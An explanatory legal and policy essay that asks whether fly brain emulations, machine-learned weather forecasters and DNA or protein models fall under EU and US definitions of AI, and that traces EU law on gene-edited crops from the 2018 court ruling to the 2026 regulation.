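A lawyer could cite Recital 12's reference to deriving models from data to argue that the EU AI Act covers the whole-brain model, but the argument seems weak. Although the model comes from data, in the form of microscope images, measuring something is different from inferring it. The engineers who wrote the fixed flood equations took the channel's width from a survey, which does not mean that the equations inferred it. The recital also refers to a capability of the AI system itself, whereas here people put the numbers from a finished map into equations they had written.

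The use of AI software to trace the neurons and predict their chemicals gives the lawyer a better argument. The European Commission stresses the techniques used to build a system, and these were machine learning. However, the software learned to recognise structures in images, not to work out how a brain should respond to sugar. If people had traced every cell by hand without mistakes, the model would have been the same. And if using an AI program's output were enough to make a system AI, a spreadsheet containing an AI weather forecast would count as AI.

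The fitted value of 0.275 also does little to make the emulation count as AI. The modellers chose it to match a single response, which takes less fitting than a regression, and the guidelines appear to exclude even regression.

The whole-brain model also doesn't fit the recital's description of ordinary software, which follows "rules defined solely by natural persons". People wrote the equations, but nobody chose the 50 million connections, which grew in a fly. The recital contrasts systems that learn with systems that follow rules people wrote, and it doesn't cover a design copied from an animal. The definition requires inference, though, so the model probably still falls outside it.

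The vision model is easier to classify, because its developers used machine learning to enable it to detect motion. They could object that they trained only 734 numbers, but the definition sets no minimum. They could also cite the Commission's exclusion for systems that use machine learning to estimate parameters for "established physics models", since equations for neurons are well established. The Commission justifies that exclusion by saying that the learning only improves computational performance. In the vision model, the learning determines what the network can do, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply.

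A more realistic emulation might be harder to exclude from the definition of AI than Shiu and colleagues' whole-brain model. The neurons in that model don't learn, and they stay silent unless someone stimulates them. Zanichelli and colleagues' scale for judging emulations runs from fixed networks to ones whose connections grow and disappear with experience. An emulation that learned as a real fly does would change its behaviour in response to its inputs, which is close to what the recital means by deriving a model from them. Ordinary neural networks also learn by rules that people write, so the emulation might still count as AI even if its developers had only copied the fly's rules for learning.

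### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected both models to a simulated fly body with 87 joints. The virtual fly walked towards food, stopped to clean dust off its antennae and then ate. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the program exchanges signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain (a real fly has more than a thousand) and passes their activity to software that moves the legs.

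The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* presents Eon's emulation as an alternative to building AI. Even if the whole-brain model is outside the legal definition of AI, the system around it is probably inside, because Eon used machine learning to train the walking software to imitate real flies. The system also includes a trained vision model, though Eon calls its signals "somewhat 'decorative'" because they barely affect what the fly does.

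In September, the male fly map prompted a wave of videos in which virtual flies appeared to play Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, a game of hitting blocks in time to music. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most didn't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly was overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw. Other projects put a trained program on top of the map or used training to change the network itself. Relabelling these as emulations to escape AI law would be easy to detect.

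For now the label matters as little in practice as it does for living neurons that play Doom.

### A system designed to think like a human

One description of AI in the American defence authorisation act for 2019 is a system "designed to think or act like a human". Read literally, this excludes the whole-brain model, because Shiu and colleagues designed it to respond like a fly. The vision model doesn't imitate a human either but, like the flood network, it probably still qualifies as AI because it learns from data.

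An emulation of a human brain would fit the description better than any existing technology. It would qualify even if its makers had measured all its parameters and trained none of them, because the description depends only on the makers' aim. South Korea's definition, which refers to the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities, would cover it just as easily.

The other federal definition, from 2020, fits a brain emulation less well. It requires a system to pursue "human-defined objectives", and an emulated person would presumably have the goals of the person whose brain was copied. Those are human goals, but nobody defined them for the machine. Unless a court looked instead at the tasks the emulation's operator set, one federal statute would treat the emulation as AI and the other would not.

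### Simulation uses computing that thresholds don't count

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates how much computing it would take to run a human brain at different levels of detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces three of these estimates. They are speeds, whereas the EU's figure of 10<sup>25</sup> is a total, so the last column shows how long an emulation running as fast as a real brain would take to reach it.

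| What the emulation includes | Operations per second | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> | 116 days |
| Detailed electrical behaviour of cells | 10<sup>22</sup> | 17 minutes |
| The cells' chemistry as well | 10<sup>25</sup> | 1 second |

These figures are very uncertain. AI Impacts (2015) found published estimates of the brain's computing power that ranged from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> operations per second.

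Running a brain emulation isn't training, however much computing it takes, so a company could run a human emulation for years without approaching the EU's or California's training-compute threshold. Researchers have already run simulations close to the size of a human brain on large computing clusters, though they used simplified cells and had no complete map of a brain to copy.

Training the vision model does count, but it takes very little computation. By the usual rule of six operations per connection, each step takes about 9 million operations. At a million steps per second, training would take about 350 years to reach even 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the EU's indicative figure for a general-purpose model.

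The law would be harder to apply to an emulation that can learn. Suppose a company built one from spiking neurons and had it study medicine for a year before offering its services. Simulating that year would take about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The EU also counts computing that improves a model before deployment, so regulators could treat the year of study as training. If the emulation was a general-purpose AI model, they could then presume that it posed systemic risk. The company would have arranged the year to make its product more capable, though it might argue that the emulation was simply living through that time, as any student does.

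Rules about hardware would apply to an emulation sooner. An emulation that needed 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second would take about 2,500 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, whatever its use.

### Is emulation a safer route?

Some researchers think governments should want emulation to succeed. In May 2023, thirty people working on neuroscience and AI met near Oxford to discuss whether faster progress on emulation could reduce the danger from AI. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulation as a possible source of software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". If such minds arrived early enough, they might help people control other kinds of AI.

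An emulation of a human brain would have human failings but lack some of the limits that restrain people. The economist Robin Hanson told the workshop that emulations would run much faster than humans and that most would be copies of a few very productive people. Copies of one badly chosen person could then do more harm than any individual could.

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, raised a different objection in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Emulation research might reveal enough about how brains learn for someone to build brain-inspired AI before an emulation is finished. Such a system could have some of the brain's abilities without any person's values. The Foresight Institute reports that people in the field have raised the same worry but haven't reached a consensus on it. The vision model is a small example of how this could happen, since its developers used machine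 learning to fill the gaps in a partial map and got a working motion detector. But they were trying to understand flies, and they didn't show that fly wiring improves AI.

The argument for emulation also depends on timing. One condition the Foresight Institute lists is that human-level AI must not be too close. Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome thought in 2023 that a human brain could be uploaded within five years. Three years later, the largest brain to be completely mapped is a fly's, while the president of OpenAI has suggested that one of its models may already count as AGI. Emulation now looks unlikely to arrive before human-level AI.

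If AI law excluded brain emulation, it would ease work on emulation, supposedly the safer route, and on the neuroscience that worried Bostrom. AI rules would still apply to anyone who trained an ordinary network with a learning method discovered in a brain. They would mostly not cover the discovery itself, unless the law also restricted research, much as MIRI proposes.

### Questions about persons

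AI laws treat the system as a product and protect the people around it. That may be the wrong approach for a human emulation, which might itself need protection. At the workshop, the philosopher Robert Long argued that emulations are a comparatively easy case for moral concern because they would be so similar to humans. The Foresight Institute's list of ethical problems includes failed uploads, breaches of privacy and the mistreatment of conscious emulations.

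Mineault says flatly that today's virtual fly brains are not conscious. The limits of the whole-brain model support his claim, since the model has no activity of its own and no memory.

Some of the AI Act's safeguards could harm a conscious human emulation. The Act requires that a person be able to interrupt high-risk systems, for example with a stop button. This is sensible for software that sorts job applications, but stopping a conscious emulation might resemble putting someone to sleep without their permission, or killing them if nobody restarted the emulation. Leaving emulations outside the Act would remove this requirement but wouldn't give them any rights.

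Consent is just as difficult, because current mapping methods destroy the brain, so the donor would be dead before the emulation existed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't cover the data of dead people, though member states may pass their own rules, and the AI Act doesn't require a donor's consent. A donor could sign a consent form beforehand, and a faithful emulation would remember signing it. A court would still have to decide whether that signature bound the emulation and whether the emulation could withdraw consent.

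## When is a scientific model treated as something other than AI?

Weather forecasters and biologists rely on models that learned from data. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude some of the machine learning inside physics simulations, and its guidelines on general-purpose models exclude models that do only one kind of work, even very large ones.

### A neural network inside a physics model

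A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes several kilometres wide and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. Most clouds are smaller than a box, and calculating how their droplets and ice crystals form is slow. Engineers can run a detailed cloud calculation many times, train a neural network to reproduce its results, and use the network in the weather model instead of the calculation, leaving the other equations unchanged.

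The European Commission gives almost exactly this case as an example of a system that isn't AI, because the network only speeds up an established simulation. Such a system can even adjust itself automatically and still fall outside the definition, provided the adjustments improve its computational performance and don't change its "decision making models in an intelligent way".

The flood laboratory could use the same exclusion. If it trained a network to solve its river equations faster, that network would probably fall outside the definition, even though it would learn from data just as the laboratory's ordinary flood network does.

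### A forecaster that replaces the physics

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, runs a conventional model called the IFS. Since February 2025 it has also run the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which has no equations for air or clouds. As Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, models of this type learn to predict the state of the atmosphere one time step ahead. To forecast further ahead, the models repeat the step, using each prediction as the next starting point.

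The AIFS is now part of everyday forecasting. An ensemble version, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather, began running alongside the IFS in July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). A second version of the AIFS added ocean waves and more land-surface data in May 2026 (Clare, Hahner and colleagues, *Implementation of AIFS v2*). *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (ECMWF, 2026) reports that the AIFS has errors 5 to 15 per cent lower than the IFS for most variables.

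The AIFS almost certainly meets the EU definition, because it learned from data how to produce its forecasts. A lawyer might still invoke the physics exclusion by arguing that the AIFS is a fast approximation of a physics model. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that machine-learned forecast models mostly learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and also depend on analyses from the IFS. But the exclusion covers learning that maintains performance while saving computation, and the AIFS produces better forecasts than the IFS, which weakens that argument.

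Neural networks that represent clouds in a weather model can raise the same difficulty. If engineers train such a network on satellite observations, it may make the model's rain forecasts more accurate as well as faster. The network still works within established physics, which favours excluding it from the definition of AI, but the Commission's example doesn't settle whether a network that also improves accuracy is excluded.

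### Risk or habit?

One argument for treating the two kinds of model differently is safety. The equations around a neural network for clouds limit what it can do, and engineers can check it against the detailed calculation it replaced. A forecasting model trained end to end gives them fewer places to look for a mistake. ECMWF's *Practical guidelines on ethical machine learning*, which concern compliance with the AI Act, separate problems that are new in data-driven forecasting from those that physics-based forecasting already had. Dependence on training data is probably one of the new problems.

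That argument is limited, because a cloud network also depends on training data, and a bad rainfall estimate from either model can lead to a missed flood warning. The AIFS also has some physical constraints, which substantially improved its rainfall forecasts. The Commission's wording mentions neither kind of safeguard. The Commission considers whether the physics model or optimisation method is "established", and suggests that long use is a sign that a system does only basic data processing. The distinction therefore seems to depend more on how long a method has been used than on the risk it poses.

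For most forecasts this makes no practical difference, because weather forecasting isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. But the list includes AI used as a safety component in a water supply. Suppose a water company uses software to decide when to open a reservoir's gates so that the dam doesn't overflow. The software is probably high-risk if it uses the laboratory's ordinary flood network. But if it uses the river equations with a network that speeds them up, the company can argue that it isn't AI, even though a failure would put people downstream in the same danger.

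The guidelines also exclude systems intended solely for "hypothesis testing", which the Commission says don't "learn, reason or model". Its only examples are a sales dashboard and software that checks the statistics in opinion polls. A regression that the laboratory uses only to test whether soil moisture affects flooding probably qualifies. The same regression would need a different exclusion if the laboratory used it to forecast floods. A neural network trained to test a theory probably wouldn't qualify, because it learns, but the Act's exemption for systems built solely for research might cover it.

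### What a general-purpose model has to generate

A model can be AI without being general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a two-part test for general-purpose models. The model must meet an indicative threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and it must be able to generate written or spoken language or turn text into images or video. Computer code counts as text.

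The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and says no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It treats image and video generators as narrower but flexible enough to qualify.

The Commission allows exceptions to its test in both directions. Its examples include several models that are not general-purpose even though they were trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, ten times the threshold. A model that only transcribes speech passes the test because it produces text, but it isn't general-purpose because it does only one job. Models built to play chess or to simulate weather or physical systems don't pass, because they don't produce language. The AIFS, a weather model, would therefore not be general-purpose however much computing its developers used.

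The threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> training operations also reflects a decision about research. An earlier draft listed several example models that took fewer operations, but the Commission dropped them as unrepresentative because academic groups and other non-commercial bodies had trained them purely for research. Some non-commercial groups now train models well above the threshold.

### Models that write DNA and proteins

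One of these groups is the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California. It worked with Nvidia and several universities to build Evo 2, a model trained to predict the next letter in DNA sequences from all kinds of organisms. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) reports that the largest version has 40.3 billion weights and trained on 9.3 trillion letters. The usual formula gives 6 × 40.3 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 9.3 × 10<sup>12</sup>, or about 2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which matches the paper's estimate. That is more than twenty times the Commission's threshold.

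ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, works on proteins. During training, its developers hid parts of each protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and description of function, and the model learned to fill them in. Brixi and colleagues put its training at 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. (The formula gives less than half of that for the 771 billion tokens they list, presumably because the model went through the data more than once.)

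Both models easily pass the first part of the EU test, but they probably fail the requirement to generate language. The Commission singled out language because it lets a model communicate and reason about many subjects. A DNA sequence doesn't do that, even though Evo 2 produces it as a string of letters, as a chatbot produces English. The developers call both models language models, and EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* describes its model as "a frontier language model for the life sciences", but the developers' label shouldn't decide the matter.

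The Commission has a better argument under the exception for unusually general models. Brixi and colleagues say they aimed for "generalist capabilities". Without training for each task, Evo 2 can estimate whether a mutation in a gene linked to breast cancer is harmful and write a DNA sequence as long as a bacterium's genome. If an image generator is flexible enough to be general-purpose, a genome generator might be too. But all of Evo 2's tasks concern biological sequences, and in its examples the Commission treats a model of physical systems as narrow, although physics covers at least as many topics. A court could decide either way, but the examples favour leaving Evo 2 out.

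Classifying Evo 2 as general-purpose would place little burden on the Arc Institute. The institute might not count as a provider if publishing a model for free isn't a commercial activity. If it did count, the open-source exemption would remove most of the paperwork, leaving mainly a copyright policy and a summary of training data that the institute has already published in full. The classification would matter more if Evo 2 or a successor proved dangerous, because the Commission would have to show that the model was general-purpose before designating it as a systemic risk.

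### The American line for biological models

The United States once took the opposite approach. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their security, safety testing and risk management if they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* points out that the lower threshold meant more oversight for biological models than for general-purpose ones.

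According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, one protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B from Tsinghua University and the company BioMap, had already used about six times the lower computing threshold. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of that threshold, and the computing used for such models was growing eight- to tenfold a year.

Epoch AI also found a gap in the lower threshold, which covers models trained "primarily" on biological data. Galactica, a 2022 language model that took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, was trained on protein and gene databases, but most of its data was ordinary text, so the threshold probably didn't apply. A model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations could learn from all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences and still not be "primarily" biological. Such a model is typically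 trained on about ten trillion tokens, and the protein sequences, at perhaps 200 tokens each, would make up only 14 per cent of that.

The table compares the American line with the EU's test for general-purpose models.

| Model | Training operations | Output | 2023 American line | EU test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> | DNA | Above it, but released after the order ended | Probably not met |
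| ESM3 | 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Protein sequence, structure and function | Above it | Probably not met |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Protein sequences | Above it | Probably not met |
| Galactica | More than 10<sup>23</sup> | Text | Probably not covered | Met |

The United States and the EU used the same number but reached opposite results for every model, because American officials were looking for models that could help people develop biological weapons, while the EU was looking for models that other companies would build into many products.

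President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* (2026). Evo 2 came out the following month, and no federal rule has replaced the order's threshold for biological models. Under an order of June 2026, developers of frontier models can voluntarily submit them to federal cybersecurity agencies, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't easily tell whether a biological model could qualify.

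The binding parts of current policy concern physical work. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a July 2026 policy against high-risk life sciences research. It applies when researchers plan to make or modify a dangerous organism, including one they designed on a computer. It doesn't prohibit purely computational work, such as building a model that could produce the design, unless a country or other "entity of concern" is involved. A second policy, of 5 November, requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must check both the customer and the sequence. These duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on the developers of design software.

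This approach is reasonable because a design on a screen can't infect anyone, and many designs won't work. Checking DNA orders also covers designs from every tool, whatever its developer calls it and however little computing it used. But the Congressional Research Service reports a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that AI could design sequences current screening tools would miss. The purchasing rule also depends on federal funding, so a privately funded laboratory could apparently use an uncertified supplier. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, had criticised earlier American rules for not binding all private suppliers, and the new policy seems to fix that only in part.

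### When a scientific model learns to talk

The EU test depends on language, so combining language with science can change a model's legal position. A language model that also analyzes proteins is general-purpose if training it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can do many tasks, regardless of its use in biology. Its developer would have the ordinary duties, such as documentation, but would have to test for biological risk only if the model also posed systemic risk.

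Biologists more often keep the two models separate. *AI for Biologists* (2026) reports that assistants built on language models increasingly use biological models as tools. A scientist types a request in English, and the assistant runs the biological model and explains the result. The biological model produces no language, so its status doesn't change. The combination is an AI system, and the duties attached to it depend on its use. If the assistant's model has systemic risk, its provider must assess that risk. The Commission's guidelines mention "expected tool use" as relevant to a model's capabilities. If the assistant's model doesn't have systemic risk, possibly no one has a duty to examine what the two models can do together.

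Someone could instead train Evo 2 itself to answer in English. Its training has already used more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so it would meet the EU test once it could write, however brief the extra training. But if it could write only short descriptions of genes, the transcription example suggests it would still be too narrow to qualify.

If a university did this work, it might be unclear who the provider was. Under the Commission's one-third rule for modified models, the university would become the provider only if the extra training took more than 7.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. But that rule assumes the original model was already general-purpose. A literal reading could leave the new model with no provider. The Commission could avoid this result, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's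 generality.

Language affects risk because people who couldn't run a biological model themselves can ask an assistant to run it for them. In its *Public comment response to RFI*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, asks the government to support research on safeguards for both biological models and AI agents in the life sciences. But experts don't need the assistant, so a test based on language may miss the users who could do the most with the model.

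### What the model learned from

People who favour light rules can point to how widely scientists use these models. Researchers have downloaded the Evo 2 models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face alone, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*. EvolutionaryScale says that two companies used an earlier ESM model to flag all sixteen worrying variants of the COVID virus before the World Health Organization designated them. Many developers are academic groups that give their models away, and reporting duties might deter some from publishing.

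The developers of Evo 2 also took a precaution that no law required by leaving the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. When Brixi and colleagues tested whether this had worked, Evo 2's scores did not correlate with how well proteins from human viruses function, and attempts to make it produce such proteins gave effectively random results.

A second model with the same design and amount of computing, but without those omissions, could be much more dangerous. The American threshold would have covered both, along with a model trained only on wheat genes, while the EU test probably covers none of them. Whether a model is "biological" is therefore a poor guide to its danger. So is the share of its data that is biological, since viruses make up only about 2 per cent of one major protein database. A rule based on particular kinds of data would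 match the danger better, but officials would have to see the data to apply it. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily judge a model trained on data that a company or state keeps secret.

Leaving data out of training isn't a permanent safeguard. Brixi and colleagues acknowledge that further training might overcome it, and anyone can download Evo 2's weights and train it further. Neither the EU's rules for general-purpose models nor current American federal policy requires a developer who does so to leave out the same data.

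## Are gene-edited crops GMOs under European law?

European lawmakers debated whether to regulate products by how they are made long before they had to define AI. The EU exempts crops altered with radiation or chemicals from its strict rules on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), and gene editing can produce the same plants. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that gene-edited plants are GMOs and don't qualify for the exemption, but a law adopted in June 2026 will free many of them from GMO rules in July 2028.

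### Three ways to change a plant's DNA

Barley resists mildew, a fungal disease, if its *MLO* gene doesn't work. To get such a plant by mutation breeding, also called random mutagenesis, a breeder exposes thousands of seeds to radiation or chemicals that damage their DNA at random, then searches the seedlings for one with a broken *MLO* gene. That plant will have many other mutations, and the breeder removes some of them by crossing it with ordinary barley.

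CRISPR-Cas9, the best-known gene-editing tool, cuts a gene's DNA at a sequence the researcher selects. When the cell repairs the cut, it often loses or adds a few nucleotides, the chemical units that make up DNA, and the gene stops working. Lawyers call this targeted or directed mutagenesis.

Transgenesis inserts a gene from a species the plant could never breed with. For example, some maize contains a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to certain insects. Most people mean transgenic crops when they talk about GMOs.

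### The directive and its exemption

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) defines a GMO as an organism, other than a human, whose genetic material someone has changed in a way that doesn't happen in nature through mating or recombination. Anyone who wants to release a GMO, even in a field trial, must first assess the environmental risks and get official consent. GMOs on the market must also be labelled, traced and monitored.

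The directive's annexes sort techniques into three groups:

- Some count as genetic modification, including the insertion of DNA from elsewhere. The list is open, so others can count too.
- A few, such as in vitro fertilisation, don't count as genetic modification at all.
- Mutagenesis counts as genetic modification, but the directive exempts the organisms it produces, provided nobody used recombinant nucleic acid molecules (roughly, DNA or RNA spliced together in a laboratory) to make them.

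The exemption simply says "mutagenesis", but recital 17 says the directive shouldn't apply to techniques with conventional uses and "a long safety record". The difference hardly mattered in 2001, because CRISPR editing was more than a decade away.

### The 2018 judgment

In March 2015 the Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and eight associations asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to make France stop exempting all mutagenesis and ban oilseed rape made herbicide-tolerant by this method. They argued that such crops could spread their tolerance to weeds, lead farmers to spray more and carry unintended mutations. The government replied that any danger came from how farmers grew the crops, and that targeted mutations resembled spontaneous or random ones. The Conseil d'État asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the exemption covered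 all mutagenesis or only the conventional kind.

The Court's adviser, Advocate General Michal Bobek, favoured a broad exemption in an opinion that *The Judgment of the CJEU of 25 July 2018 on Mutagenesis* calls "fairly pro-biotech". The judges disagreed, and the law firm Sidley (2018) notes that their ruling also went against the position of the European Commission and all six governments that took part, including France's.

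The first of two steps in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2018) is to classify every plant produced by mutagenesis as a GMO, because radiation, chemicals and genetic engineering all alter DNA in ways that don't occur naturally. Even a barley variety from the 1960s is a GMO if its breeder used radiation.

In the second step, the judges said that they had to read the exemption strictly, as an exception to a protective rule, and that the word "mutagenesis" alone didn't settle which techniques it covered. They therefore turned to recital 17 and to the precautionary principle, under which the EU may act before science has proved a risk. In their view, editing could have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene, and could produce new varieties far faster than random mutagenesis. They concluded that the exemption covers only techniques with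 conventional uses and a long safety record, which excludes those that appeared or mostly developed after 2001.

In *Regulation of gene-edited plants in Europe*, the plant scientist Holger Puchta complains that the Court ignored scientific arguments and applied the old law literally. The first complaint is the stronger one, since the judges took their account of the risks largely from the French court and cited no scientific assessment. They also didn't examine whether editing breaks the condition about recombinant molecules, which it often does because many laboratories deliver CRISPR by temporarily inserting a foreign gene. The second complaint seems wrong, because a literal reading of "mutagenesis" would have helped the gene editors, and the Court narrowed the word by looking at the directive's purpose.

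The ruling changed the legal status of plants that were already growing. *Europe's first and last field trial of gene-edited plants?* (Faure and Napier, 2018) describes a British trial of edited camelina, an oilseed crop, that began on 5 June 2018 with government approval. Seven weeks later, the ruling made those plants legally GMOs. Stefan Jansson, a Swedish researcher, photographed his edited cabbage before and after the ruling. "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO," he told *Nature* (quoted in EU Law Analysis, 2018).

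### When an old technique changes

A test based on long use leaves it unclear how to treat an updated version of an old technique. Conventional mutation breeders treat seeds or whole plants with chemicals or radiation. Others apply the same treatments to cells in a dish (in vitro) and then grow complete plants from them. In 2020 the Conseil d'État decided that the in vitro method had mostly developed after 2001 and so wasn't exempt. The French government didn't carry out the decision, partly because the Commission objected, and the farmers' union went back to court.

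The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the question in February 2023. According to its press release, *Techniques of genetic modification* (2023), an altered version of an exempt technique loses the exemption if the alteration is likely to produce genetic changes of a different nature or at a different rate. Growing cells in a dish does not by itself end the exemption, so in vitro random mutagenesis stays exempt. The judges observed that the exemption would be useless if any alteration ended it.

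Both sides welcomed parts of the judgment. In Euroseeds' *European Court of Justice clarifies the non-GMO status of in-vitro mutagenesis* (2023), Garlich von Essen of the seed industry association said that it gave legal clarity for varieties that had been on sale for years. The organic farming movement's response, IFOAM Organics Europe's *European Court of Justice decision on ‘in vitro’ mutagenesis strengthens 2018 ruling*, presents the judgment as confirmation that GMO law still covers gene editing.

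The 2023 test makes a technique's age less important than the 2018 judgment had suggested, because a recent variation on an exempt technique can also be exempt if its results are similar. The test covers only variations that alter DNA by the same process as the exempt technique. CRISPR uses a different process, so the test doesn't help a barley breeder who uses it, even if the resulting plant is identical to an exempt one.

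### The 2026 law

Governments had asked the Commission in 2019 to study the consequences of the first ruling. The Commission concluded in its 2021 study that GMO law was unfit for some edited plants, and it proposed a new law in July 2023. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in December 2025 and adopted the law on 17 June 2026.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants that developers make by targeted mutagenesis or cisgenesis. Cisgenesis inserts DNA from the same species or one that breeders can cross with it, such as a wild relative. Transgenic plants remain under the old rules, as do edited animals and microorganisms. The regulation divides the plants it covers into two categories:

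| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those that count as equivalent to conventional plants | All the others |
| Before release | Officials check the category; no risk assessment | Risk assessment and consent |
| Labels | "NGT-1" and an identification number on seed; no GMO label on food | GMO labels on seed and food |
| National bans on growing | Not under GMO law | Allowed |
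| Organic farming | Forbidden | Forbidden |

To be in category 1, an edited plant must meet limits on the size and number of its changes. A developer can delete any amount of DNA but can insert or replace at most 20 nucleotides at a time. Each protein-coding sequence can have at most three such changes. A developer can insert a longer stretch of DNA from a related plant, but normally not where it would interrupt one of the edited plant's own genes.

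The total is limited to 20 changes "per monoploid genome", or 20 for each copy of the plant's basic set of chromosomes. Barley has two copies, so apparently it can have 40 changes, and bread wheat, which has six, can have 120. Mildew-resistant barley would need only one small deletion in each copy of *MLO*, far below the limit.

These numbers are meant to reflect what happens in nature and in conventional breeding. They don't measure danger, because one change in the wrong gene could matter more than forty harmless ones. The regulation describes the check as technical, with no assessment of risk. If nobody objects, a national authority can complete the check in under three months.

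A plant that tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticidal substance can't be in category 1, however few genetic changes it has. The regulation's stated reason for excluding herbicide-tolerant plants is that they can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". Yet the exclusion applies only to edited and cisgenic plants. Herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape from random mutagenesis, which the French farmers' union complained about in 2015, is still exempt from EU GMO law, though the 2018 judgment lets individual countries regulate it.

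The new system still regulates edited plants partly by how developers made them, although the law firm Osborne Clarke describes it as based only on their final genetic make-up. Two barley plants may have the same DNA, but if only one was edited, its developer must have it verified and label its seed, and organic farmers can't grow it. None of these rules apply to the other plant. The regulation also defines the edited one as "a genetically modified plant" but exempts it from the rules for GMOs.

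The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 17 July 2028. The European Commission confirms that edited plants remain under the existing GMO rules until then. The Commission still has to adopt detailed rules on what developers must submit, and it collected comments on them in September.

### What the 2018 ruling did to research

The most direct evidence of how breeding companies responded to the ruling is a Euroseeds survey reported in *Potential, Challenges, and Threats for the Application of New Breeding Techniques*. About 40 per cent of small and medium-sized companies and 33 per cent of large ones said they had stopped or reduced work with the new techniques after the ruling. Among companies with major markets outside the EU, all the large ones and about a fifth of the smaller ones had moved the focus of their product development out of the EU.

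The companies were surveyed through their own trade association and wanted the law changed, so they had a reason to emphasise the damage. But even these companies reported that the ruling had much less effect on work to discover what genes do, which is largely what they use editing for, because this work doesn't lead to a product that the directive regulates. The damage seems to have been concentrated in the later stages, when a company decides whether to develop a variety for sale.

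Other reports support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Soon after the ruling, the Dutch university Wageningen announced in *Breeding companies are relocating outside the EU because of European ruling* that clients were withdrawing research assignments and companies were deciding to move research departments abroad. The university was not a neutral observer, because it benefited from such assignments. The seed company KWS told the trade magazine Managing IP that a shared licensing platform for CRISPR patents had become less urgent (*European GMO ruling stems CRISPR patent pool efforts*). *The evolving landscape around genome editing in agriculture* reports that only 8 per cent of agricultural CRISPR patents came from Europe, compared with 60 per cent from China and 26 per cent from the United States. Without figures from before the ruling, these percentages can't show what the ruling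 changed.

Field trials are easier to count, because researchers must notify the authorities of each one. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* found 1,687 notifications from 1991 to 2001 but only 868 from 2002 to 2018, a fall from more than 150 a year to about 51. The latest decline began in 2010, eight years before the judgment, and vandalism by opponents contributed to it. European farmers also grew hardly any GM crops. In 2017 they grew one approved crop, an insect-resistant maize, on 131,535 hectares, according to *The Economics of Regulating New Plant Breeding Technologies*.

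The ruling didn't end trials of edited plants. *Improving abiotic stress tolerance of forage grasses* reports that EU countries had authorised at least 14 trials of plants edited with CRISPR-Cas9 by early 2023. Such trials were uncommon elsewhere too. *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* found 187 trials of biotech crops in 30 countries in 2022 and 2023, of which only 23, in six countries, involved edited plants. That count may be too low, because countries that exempt edited crops, such as some in the Americas, may not require researchers to register trials. The edited plants in all 23 trials would have fitted the Commission's proposed category 1.

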